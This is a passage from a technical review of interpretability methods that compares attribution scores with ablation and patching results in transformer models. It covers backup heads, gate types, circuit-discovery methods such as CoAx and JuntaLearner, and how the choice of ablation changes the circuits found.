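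Direct contributions can predict ablation effects much better than this. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found strong agreement between the two for individual attention heads on its reasoning prompts. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranked Qwen3-8B's heads by their contributions to the logits and mean-ablated the top 50. The model's score on a retrieval test fell from 0.401 to zero, while ablating random heads left it at 0.358 or higher. Both studies compared only attention heads, so their rankings leave out the early MLPs, which had the largest patching effects in Skywork.

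How much an intervention changes the output also depends on which other components favor the same output. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign but does the rest of the arithmetic correctly. They used direct contributions to locate the choice of sign in late MLPs in both Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4. Subtracting a "sign" direction from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 new errors in which Llama had wrongly written a minus sign in an integral. The same edit corrected almost none of Phi-4's errors. In Phi-4, about 15 layers contribute to the sign, and the chosen sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits.

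### Weight gradients in small transformers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Each had four layers, with four heads and one MLP per layer, so Ye could ablate all 20 components individually. Ye trained the models on lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on lists of eight to eleven. For each model, Ye picked a test length at which the model got between 20% and 75% of lists exactly right, so that ablation could visibly lower its accuracy.

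Ye's attribution score is the average size of the gradient with respect to a component's weights:

$$G_c = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{\lVert \nabla_{W_c} L_b \rVert}{\sqrt{N_c}}$$

where *L_b* is the model's loss on batch *b*, *W_c* the component's weights, *N_c* their number, and *B* = 50. For heads, the weights are the value and output matrices. The score measures how strongly a small change in the weights would affect the loss. It includes no activation difference and no second prompt, so it is a much cruder measure than attribution patching. Researchers do use it to decide which components to prune.

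The causal measure was the loss of accuracy when Ye replaced a component's output with its mean. Across nine models trained on reversal, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged 0.72. Across ten trained on sorting, it averaged 0.27 and ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. Zero ablation gave similar averages of 0.73 for reversal and 0.34 for sorting.

Most of the mismatch was related to layer. Ye called a component undervalued if it ranked at least six places higher by ablation than by gradient, and overvalued if the reverse. In the sorting models, the second layer had 21 overvalued heads and one undervalued head, while the last layer had 17 undervalued heads and no overvalued ones. Average gradients were also more than three times as large in the second layer as in the last (0.172 compared with 0.052). The mismatch may therefore arise partly because the score is higher in some layers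 regardless of what their heads do.

Ye then ablated the top two components of each kind together. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across models.

| Task | Undervalued components | Overvalued components |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | −36.4 ± 22.8 | −10.1 ± 10.4 |
| Sorting | −13.9 ± 9.4 | −25.4 ± 23.2 |

The selection rule produces some of the difference in the reversal results, so they are weaker evidence against the gradient score than they appear. A component counts as undervalued partly because ablating it does a lot of damage, so damage in the joint test is unsurprising. The sorting results are more informative because they go against the selection rule. Ablating components that Ye had classified as unimportant did more damage than ablating those classified as essential.

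A further test on sorting explains why. Ablating the overvalued components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, but ablating them together lowered it by 43.8 points. Ablating them together reduced accuracy to zero in two of the ten models, one of which had become slightly more accurate, on average, when only one was ablated.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict. That figure compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component, but if the effects simply added, the joint loss would equal the sum of the individual losses. Ye doesn't report how many components each joint ablation removed. The ten models had 35 overvalued heads, an average of 3.5 each. If the joint ablation removed all of them, the individual losses would add up to about 11 points per model, and the joint damage would be roughly four times that sum. This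 is still a large effect, though the ratio is high partly because Ye selected components with small individual effects.

The joint test also changes how we should judge the gradient score. If the model depends on the group, high scores for its members are not obviously wrong, even though each member looked dispensable when ablated individually. This weakens Ye's conclusion that gradients overvalue these components by failing to detect redundancy. The gradient score still does not distinguish a component that the model needs on its own from one that others can replace.

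Ye leaves open whether the pattern occurs in pretrained language models. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied several kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, in one such model. Ablating ten leading heads together had an effect 0.96 times the sum of their individual effects for one kind of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. Joint effects can thus exceed the sum in at least one language model, but the excess is much smaller than in Ye's results.

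The drop from 0.72 to 0.27 is even weaker evidence about attribution patching. Ye compared the gradient ranking with activation patching in one model and found a correlation of −0.445, but the ranking used the same weight-based gradient score. A proper test would multiply activation differences by activation gradients in the sorting models and compare the result with exact patches.

### Credit from a single run

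Attribution can also fail for lack of a second condition. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, introduced a method called UNPACK that traces a prediction back through the model from a single forward pass, without gradients or patches. It holds every attention weight and neuron activation at its value from that run and proceeds as follows:

1. Give each component a starting credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit difference.
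2. Divide a head's credit among the token positions it attends to, and an MLP's credit among its neurons.
3. Pass each part of the credit back to the earlier components that determined it. For a neuron, these are the components that contributed to its input. For a head, one third of the credit goes to the components behind its query, one third to those behind its key, and one third to those behind its value.
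4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

In step 2, a part gets credit in proportion to *r_i*, the amount it adds along the direction in which the credit is travelling. That is the logit-difference direction at the output and the layer's own output further back. Opposing parts can make simple division unstable. Suppose an MLP has a credit of 1 and two neurons that add 5 and −4. Dividing by their sum would give them credits of 5 and −4, and the amplification would grow with every step back. Chen and colleagues therefore set a minimum size for the divisor:

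$$I_i = I\,\frac{r_i}{D} \qquad\qquad \lvert D \rvert = \max\left( \Big\lvert \sum_k r_k \Big\rvert,\; 0.8 \sum_k \lvert r_k \rvert \right)$$

where *D* has the same sign as the sum of the *r_k*. In the example *D* is 7.2, so the neurons get 0.69 and −0.56. This prevents the amplification, but the credits now add up to only 0.14, so most of the original credit is lost.

The procedure can also start from a head inside the model, to find which components feed it. Chen and colleagues did this for three connections in the indirect object circuit of GPT-2 small. When they left out heads in the first layer (layer 0), the expected heads ranked at or near the top. S-inhibition heads, for example, ranked first among the heads that feed the name movers' queries. When they included layer 0, its heads took most of the top places.

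To test whether this credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues made a matched control for each of 100 prompts. The controls use the same template with three different names, so there is no repeated name to detect. The table shows some of the heads that feed each part of the circuit and their average share of the credit.

| Receiving heads | Feeding head | Role in the published circuit | Share on task | Share on control |
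|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.46% | 0.60% |
| Name movers | 0.8 | none | 13.26% | 13.61% |
| S-inhibition | 3.0 | duplicate-token | 4.39% | 0.21% |
| S-inhibition | 5.5 | induction | 3.01% | 0.25% |
| S-inhibition | 0.1 | duplicate-token | 10.82% | 14.65% |
| Induction | 4.11 | previous-token | 2.92% | 0.46% |
| Induction | 0.9 | none | 8.30% | 10.00% |

The shares of heads 3.0, 5.5 and 4.11 fell by 84% to 95% on the control, and that of head 8.6 fell by 59%. Layer-0 heads kept large shares, and Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, a constant the model adds whatever the input. Judged on the task prompts alone, head 0.8 appears to matter nine times as much to the name movers as head 8.6. But the control shows that head 0.8 would receive nearly all of its credit without the task.

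However, head 0.1 is one of the duplicate-token heads that Wang and colleagues identified by path patching, and its share went up on the control, so comparing credit between prompts would wrongly exclude it. This is probably because credit measures how much a head contributes, not what information its output contains. Head 0.1 writes at every position, so it could signal a repeated name on one prompt and write something equally large but unrelated on the other, and receive about the same credit for both. Subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's before computing credit, as attribution patching does, would preserve the change in content. The control therefore corrects most of the misleading credit in this circuit, but it works less well for heads that are always active.

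Layer-0 credit can be correct. Chen and colleagues also scored components of five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by how strongly they affect the inputs of later layers. They then cut a component off from all later attention layers or all later MLPs and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. The rank correlation between score and damage averaged 0.72 to 0.96 within each layer and was 0.67 to 0.95 across layers. A component that contributes to every prompt is important for predicting text in general, so its credit is misleading only when the question is what the model does differently on one task.

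Chen and colleagues had no matched control for the Greater-Than task, so they removed the embedding, the layer-0 heads and the first MLP from the rankings. This improved the expected components' median ranks from 4–10 to 2–3.5. It helped because they already knew which components were taking up the top ranks. In an unfamiliar circuit, the same step could remove an essential component.

### What a better score would need

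When an attribution score and an intervention measure different quantities, making the score more accurate does not resolve their disagreement. This is the main problem in the reward models, where direct contributions at one token are compared with the effects of patching whole layers at every position. Ye's study has the same problem because it compares sensitivity to weight changes with the effects of removing entire components. The remedy is to measure the same quantity both ways. For example, one can use path patching to replace only a component's direct route to the output, then compare the effect with the component's direct contribution.

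A poor approximation is a different problem. Attribution patching estimates the same quantity that exact patching measures, so any gap between them is an error in the estimate. The error is often due to saturation, and a second-order correction can reduce it. It varies in size from model to model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, their rank correlation was 0.972. In another model, π0.5, attribution patching predicted that one type of altered instruction would have the largest positive effect, but exact patching measured a negative effect.

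UNPACK's layer-0 credit has neither problem. The decomposition may describe a single run quite well, but identifying which parts of the computation are specific to the task requires comparing that run with a second condition. The same may be true of the last MLP in the reward models, if its 5.60 is a contribution to one reply.

### Attribution as a filter

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this criticism because they don't treat the scores as final. Nanda and *AtP* both recommend using attribution patching only as a filter, then running exact patches on the top-ranked components.

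*AtP* also rejects direct contributions as a filter for causal importance, because they miss components that act only through others. In the Skywork example, a researcher who patched the top three components ranked by direct contribution would have found almost no effect and stopped before testing the first MLP. The example had only 64 components, so there was little need for a filter.

Filtering the heads in Ye's sorting models by weight gradients would have failed in two ways. The undervalued heads in the last layer would often have ranked too low to reach the patching stage. The overvalued heads would have reached it but then been rejected when ablated individually, even though the model depends on them as a group.

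UNPACK's scores might work as a filter if the shortlist were long enough. Patching with activations from the control prompts would then reject layer-0 heads whose output is unrelated to repetition, and it could keep head 0.1. But including layer 0 drops the median rank of the S-inhibition heads from 4 to 15 among the heads that feed the name movers, so a shortlist of ten would usually leave them out.

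Patching the top candidates provides no direct evidence about the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested whether errors in the highest estimates predict errors in the lower ones. They patched the highest-scoring neurons and shifted all the other estimates by the median error. This made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

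Spending part of the budget on a sample from all levels of the ranking worked better. With 256 exact patches per layer, this reduced the average error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with spending the same computing time on the highest-scoring neurons. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects. The sample mainly improves the estimates for the many neurons with smaller effects. Applying a single shift to all of them cannot identify one important neuron with an unusually low score.

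The random-group test that *AtP* uses to look for missed components assumes that effects roughly add up, but they clearly did not in Ye's sorting models. Even a correct upper limit on any single missed effect would not rule out a group of components that matter only together.

The patching step can also go wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared two ways of ablating the same heads, one of them taken from existing code that intervened at the wrong point in the layer. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Verifying candidates with the faulty code would have rejected good ones and kept bad ones.

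Testing the whole circuit for faithfulness can show that the filter may have missed something, but not which low-scoring components to add. This test is a form of what Heimersheim and Nanda call confirmatory patching.

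## Backup heads and effects that appear only jointly

The backup name movers in GPT-2 small matter little until the main name movers are ablated. Gong, Lu and colleagues (*Conditional Co-Ablation*, 2026) ablated the three name movers on the indirect object task, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers fixed the backup heads' outputs at their values from the intact run, so that these heads couldn't respond to the ablation, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

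Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Ablating only the name movers, or only a single backup in the intact model, would suggest that the ablated heads hardly matter.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways several components can feed one receiver. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all its inputs; in an OR gate, any one input is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each input adds its own amount independently of the others.

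The toy transformer has two heads, A and B. Each outputs 1 when active and 0 when ablated, except that an active B outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. The receiver computes ReLU(*x* − 1) for AND, 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) for OR, and ReLU(*x*) for ADDER, where *x* is the sum of the two heads' outputs.

| Gate | Output with both heads | With A alone | With neither | Effect of ablating A, then B, in the intact model | Effect of restoring A, then B, in the ablated model |
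|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 1.5 |

The AND and OR rows give a numerical example of Heimersheim and Nanda's point that necessity and sufficiency tests find different components. In the intact model, each head of the AND gate gets full credit and each head of the OR gate gets zero. In the ablated model, the credits are reversed. The gradient in the intact model is also zero for both OR heads, because the function is flat when both are active.

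Most discovery methods put corrupted values into the clean run, so they handle AND gates well but OR gates badly. When either of two inputs, A or B, is enough to activate an OR gate, corrupting only one has no effect. EAP scores each input separately and finds neither. ACDC tests them in sequence and finds one, because B becomes essential once A has been removed. The order of testing determines which input it keeps. Faithfulness tests don't reveal the input ACDC removed, because the other is enough. Removing the whole circuit does reveal it, because the model can still perform the task using that input.

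Chen and colleagues therefore score every edge in both directions and add the scores, reversing signs where necessary so that a helpful edge has the same sign in both. For EAP, this takes one extra backward pass, on the corrupted prompt. To identify the gates, they build one circuit from each direction. They label an edge AND if only corrupting the clean run finds it, OR if only restoring the corrupted run finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two circuits need to be about the same size, because otherwise the larger one's surplus edges would be mislabeled as AND or OR. Even at equal sizes, an ADDER edge near the cutoff can appear in only one circuit, so the labels are least reliable for weak edges.

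They tested the procedure on three tasks in GPT-2 small. Removing a two-direction circuit damaged the behaviour more than removing a one-direction circuit with the same number of edges, and the gap was largest for EAP. Faithfulness improved clearly for EAP but hardly changed for ACDC. The gates that ACDC found on the indirect object task also made sense. Inputs to the same OR gate nearly always had the same function; for example, several induction heads fed one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined inputs with different functions, such as a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head feeding an induction head.

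A dormant backup head is harder to find than an input to an OR gate. Both inputs of an OR gate are active in the clean run, so copying either one into the corrupted run restores the output. A backup head that is inactive in the clean run has no contribution to copy, so patching in both directions would still miss it.

### Removing the primary circuit first

Conditional Co-Ablation, or CoAx, looks for such backups by first removing the components they back up. The researcher supplies a primary set *S*, such as the three name movers. CoAx then measures the effect of ablating each remaining component *u* twice, once in the intact model and once with *S* already ablated, and scores the growth:

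$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

Here *z* stands for the logits, and its subscript lists the ablated components. The function ℰ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change ℰ, and computing it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A component that matters equally in both states scores zero, even if it is important.

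Gong and colleagues also prove that scores from the intact model alone can fail completely. Suppose the output is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it isn't, and the backup's activation *b* is 1. In the intact model, ablating the backup leaves the output at 1 and the gradient with respect to *b* is zero, so the backup gets the same scores as a component with no connection to the output. Once the primary set is ablated, ablating the backup as well changes the output from 1 to 0.

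The test on GPT-2 small was to pick out the eight known backup heads from the 141 heads that are not name movers. The table gives each score's AUC; an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | intact | 0.581 |
| Single ablation | intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | intact | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the ablation effect | name movers removed | 0.758 |
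| CoAx | difference between the two states | 0.941 |

Most of the success in finding the backups comes from comparing scores with and without the name movers. Taking the same difference with AtP\* scores gave an AUC of 0.938, so even gradients can find the backups if the researcher computes them in both states. The choice of primary set also matters. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the AUC fell to 0.40.

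The task is somewhat easier than it sounds because researchers originally identified these backups largely by how their direct contributions changed when the name movers were missing, and ranking heads by that change gives an AUC of 0.971. A more independent test is to ablate the name movers and freeze the selected heads at their outputs from the intact model. Freezing CoAx's top eight heads removed 0.90 of the logit difference, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads (with a standard deviation of 0.37). CoAx's selection therefore accounted for more of the repair than the documented backups did.

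Other tests favour CoAx less clearly. One compared how strongly the circuit and the full model respond to removing the name movers. The gap was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.24 after adding CoAx's eight heads, but adding the heads with the largest effects in the damaged model reduced it to 0.18. Another test removed the name movers along with the selected heads and compared the result with removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart for CoAx and 1.24 apart for random heads. The CoAx gap is too large to be the close match that Gong and colleagues describe. However, the full output distributions matched much better for CoAx than for random heads.

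Evidence from other circuits is weaker still. The CoAx score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests on four groups of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In each of eight other models, the additional induction heads that CoAx chose completed a circuit better than random heads did. They did better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in five of the eight.

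The method needs only two evaluations per head plus two shared ones, which take about six minutes for Llama 3.1 8B with 48 prompts. Its main restriction is that it requires knowing the primary circuit in advance.

### Learning which sets to patch

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, drop that requirement. They start from a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

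The equivalent in a model is to patch one component while pinning later ones to their original values so they can't compensate. The pinned components are called witnesses. In GPT-2 small, ordinary patching gave the name movers an effect of 0.14 and the backups 0.74. Averaged over different choices of witnesses, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60, so the name movers ranked above the backups.

Trying every combination of patched heads and witnesses is impossible in a real model. The method, JuntaLearner, instead learns which sets are worth patching:

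1. Give every head an inclusion score, starting at zero.
2. Add random noise to the scores and select the *k* heads with the highest totals.
3. Patch the selected heads with their values from the corrupted prompt, optionally pinning some later heads to their clean values, and measure how far the logit difference falls.
4. Use an approximate gradient to raise the scores of heads whose inclusion makes the fall larger.
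5. Repeat with smaller and smaller sets. In GPT-2 small, *k* goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
6. Rank the heads by their gradients summed over the whole run, after normalizing each step and capping extreme values.

A large set can contain both a head and its backup, so patching the whole set can expose an effect that patching either head alone would not. Patching smaller sets then helps to separate the heads that matter from those that were only in the same set.

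The compute needed for training depends on the number of training steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, training took 14 to 16 minutes, while exact patching of every head took 97 minutes. On GPT-2 small and Qwen3 1.7B, exact patching was two to eight times faster than training.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the rankings on five tasks in each of these three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured "kill", the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit's heads take corrupted values, and "net", which is kill minus the average damage to the model's other tasks. Their summary of each measure gives small circuits much more weight than CPR and CMD do. Higher scores are better on every measure.

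| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP, signed | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG, signed | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, absolute | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
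| EAP, absolute | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Matryoshka Attribution also learns a ranking, but it trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as is done when measuring faithfulness. Its worst-case faithfulness was 0.42, the best of any method.

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods, but with one setting per model it only matches exact patching of single heads, which ignores interactions. The tuned version looks better partly because it uses the best of 24 to 76 configurations for each task and model, chosen by the same score shown in the table. The results also depend a good deal on the sign of the scores. Ranking EAP's heads by signed instead of absolute score raises its kill from 0.39 to 0.56, presumably because absolute scores bring in heads that work against the answer, and removing those helps the model.

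Witnesses helped less than the motivating example suggests. Pinning all eligible later heads lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3 it raised the net measure but lowered the other two. None of the three default settings uses this pinning. Patching sets of heads helped more. Training on shrinking sets improved every measure in every model compared with training on single heads throughout. Interactions therefore affect which heads the learner finds, but for these tasks the strongest practical reason to use JuntaLearner is its speed on large models.

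### Reaction or standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair occurs because later components constantly counteract an earlier one, and ablating the earlier one only removes this opposition. This differs from the usual account, in which a backup takes over when the main component fails.

Comparing an intact run with an ablated run can't show whether a backup compensates gradually or switches on at a threshold. Suppose the main component writes *a*, which is normally 1, and the backup always writes 1 − *a*. The backup writes 0 in the intact model and 1 when ablation sets *a* to 0, so it seems to switch on, although it follows the same rule in both runs. A backup that stays at 0 until *a* falls below 0.5 and then jumps to 1 would give the same two readings. Setting *a* to 0.75 would distinguish them, because the first backup would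 write 0.25 and the second would write 0.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore change the main component by degrees. They take two prompts with opposite answers and record the component's activation on each, *a*(*x*) and *a*(*x*′). With *m* for the midpoint and Δ for *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*), they set the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

A dose λ of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two prompts, and −1 gives it the other prompt's value. Any ordinary ablation also corresponds to some dose. If the activation is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which moves it well past the other prompt's value. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but the dose varies from pair to pair. For name mover 9.6, it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of pairs.

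At each dose, they measure how much a later component *r* supports the correct answer. To do this, they replace its activation with the value it takes on the partner prompt at the corresponding dose, and record how far the answer's margin falls. They then fit a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, which supports the answer more as the main component's signal weakens. One with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on.

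In the main experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then used the weights alone to choose 81 later components, mostly neurons, that promote or suppress words related to truth. Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, 52 negative and 16 positive. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ to within a median of 9% of each component's range. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the component's input weights align with the main neuron's output vector, which suggests that the coupling is a property of the trained model rather than an artifact of the intervention.

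They repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the main components. Seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover that lowers the score of "Mary" less when the name movers write less of it.

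Only four of the eight backups in Wang and colleagues' list (10.2, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9) followed the line. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 work in parallel with the two name movers, in the same layer, so their outputs can't respond when the name movers are dosed or ablated. Ablating 9.0 and 9.7 may still do more damage once the name movers are gone.

The straight line is only an approximation. In the true-or-false experiment, a curve through the same three fitted points predicted the held-out doses with about a sixth of the line's squared error. The responses are also averages over hundreds of prompt pairs, so they could rise smoothly even if a component switched on abruptly in every pair, but at a different dose each time. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that has almost no coupling in the intact model and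 becomes active only under ablation.

The results of Gong and colleagues also fit both accounts. The backups responded more as the experimenters removed one, two and then three name movers, and they already made a combined contribution of 0.57 in the intact model. CoAx would give a high score both to the backup that always writes 1 − *a* and to the one that jumps, so it finds the right heads whichever account is true.

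Three experiments would help to separate the accounts:

- Plot the response for individual prompts. Standing opposition predicts a gradual change in each one, while a switch predicts a jump.
- Strengthen the name movers' signal slightly, with a dose above 1. Standing opposition predicts that the backups will contribute even less than usual, while a switch triggered by loss predicts no change. The published doses stop at 1.
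- Compare ablation with dosing in heads 10.1 and 10.6. At every dose between 1 and −1, the name movers still write names, even if they are the wrong ones or a mixture. A head that responds only when the signal is missing would respond to ablation and not to the doses.

### Groups of heads that are active together

To find heads that work as a group, Gong and colleagues also tried ranking heads by how often they were active together. This recovered the backups almost as well as CoAx did, with an AUC of 0.93, but removing the selected heads reproduced the effect of removing the documented backups much less well. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* reports ablation tests of such groups in three models with about a billion active parameters or fewer.

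The method records each head's largest attention weight at one position in each of 2,000 examples and marks whether it is above or below that head's median. It then clusters heads whose marks tend to agree. Known head classes were used to help choose the number of clusters and the cluster to test, so the search relied partly on prior knowledge. The table compares how zeroing each selected group and zeroing five random groups of the same size changed the model's loss, which is higher when predictions are worse.

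| Model | Text | Heads | Change in loss | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
| Pythia 1B | repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo 1B | natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia 1B | natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, examples used to find the group | natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
| OLMoE, other examples | natural | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

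The groups in OLMo and Pythia passed, though Pythia's 25 heads, spread over seven layers, passed only weakly. The neatest group was OLMo's five heads in the first layer, and zeroing them did slightly more damage than zeroing all 16 heads in that layer. But OLMo predicted the right token in only 1% of these examples to begin with, so we can learn little from this group about how the model succeeds at the task.

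On natural text, OLMo's accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%, a much larger drop than any random group caused. But the selected heads were all in the first two layers, while the random groups appear to have come from the whole model, so the difference may arise because early heads are more important. On repeated sequences, where the random groups came from the same layers as the selected heads, the margins between selected and random groups were much smaller.

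Pythia's result on natural text depends on the measure. The loss barely rose, but the correct token's logit fell by 3.0. The paper attributes this mismatch to later components rebuilding the output. A simpler possible explanation is that the other tokens' logits fell by about as much, which would leave the probabilities and the loss almost unchanged. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the group matters.

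The group in OLMoE failed. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router distributes each token's processing among 64 MLPs in every layer. Clustering all the natural-text examples recovered none of the known head classes. When the examples were sorted by routing pattern, the clusters in one set of 637 matched the known classes better than those in any of ten random splits. But zeroing the best cluster from that set lowered the loss, and lowered it more on examples outside the set.

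The other measures are less decisive. On the examples used to find the group, accuracy hardly changed and the correct token's logit fell, as expected of a real circuit, although the paper counts it as a failure. One group in one mixture-of-experts model is also too little evidence to attribute the failure to the architecture. The group's 22 heads were spread across eight layers, making it about as scattered as the group in Pythia that barely passed.

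## Whether another contrast gives another circuit

A different contrast produces different activation differences, so attribution may well return a different circuit. But circuits also change under the same contrast when the ablation, the settings or the sample of prompts changes. Researchers therefore need to know how much of a change in the circuit comes from the method before they interpret it as a change in mechanism.

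### The ablation as part of the task

In 2024, Miller and colleagues re-examined three published circuits, including the IOI circuit. Another, in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, identifies which of three sports a named athlete plays. Its discoverers had tested it with mean ablation, but its accuracy fell to zero with resampled values. An average over many athletes favours no particular sport, whereas values from another athlete's prompt push the model towards that athlete's sport. The score also depends on how many prompts are averaged. Miller and colleagues reproduced the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit only when they averaged over about four prompts, and larger sets gave higher scores.

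Miller and colleagues concluded that the ablation is part of the task's definition. Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever makes the model output a name at all, but under mean ablation over similar prompts it need not. Either ablation is valid, but mixing them can make a discovery method look less accurate than it is. Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC and two other methods on small transformers compiled from programs. Their reference circuits contained every edge that the program needs under zero ablation, while the methods searched with resampled values, which preserve any information common to all inputs. When Miller and colleagues used resampled values for the reference circuits too, and made all three methods ablate edges, each method recovered the reference perfectly.

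The problem persists in *Circuit Condensation*, which tests its circuits with values from the corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, its Docstring circuits in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. In models without the paper's special training, most of the circuits that still worked under every kind of ablation kept more than half of the model's edges.

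Ablation can also give a circuit an ability that the model lacks. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the IOI circuit on prompts in which both names occur twice. These prompts add a short sentence about Mary before the one in which John gives the drink. A circuit that discards the repeated name should fail on these prompts. In a third version, "Mary" occurs three times.

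| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The longer prompts make the task harder for the full model but hardly affect the circuit. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the published circuit, the duplicate-token and induction heads receive input from only one repeated name, the second "John". Mean ablation removes what they would have detected at the second "Mary". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names. In the isolated circuit, it attends mostly to "John", which is always the wrong answer, and this helps the circuit avoid that name.

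The same study also found that new prompts do not always give a new circuit. The circuits found on the longer prompts contained all the original heads, with some extra edges from the added words. Their edges overlapped with the original ones by 92% and 85%.

### Variation between single inputs

Most methods average edge scores over a dataset before choosing the circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of replacing each edge's value in GPT-2 small with its corrupted one, separately for every IOI prompt in their dataset. An edge's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average. With EAP's linear estimates, the variation often exceeded the average, so the estimation adds noise to effects that already differ between prompts.

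Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of that mean. An edge far above the cutoff will stay in the circuit, but edges near the cutoff can easily move in or out of it, so the circuit can be much less stable than the average scores used to select it.

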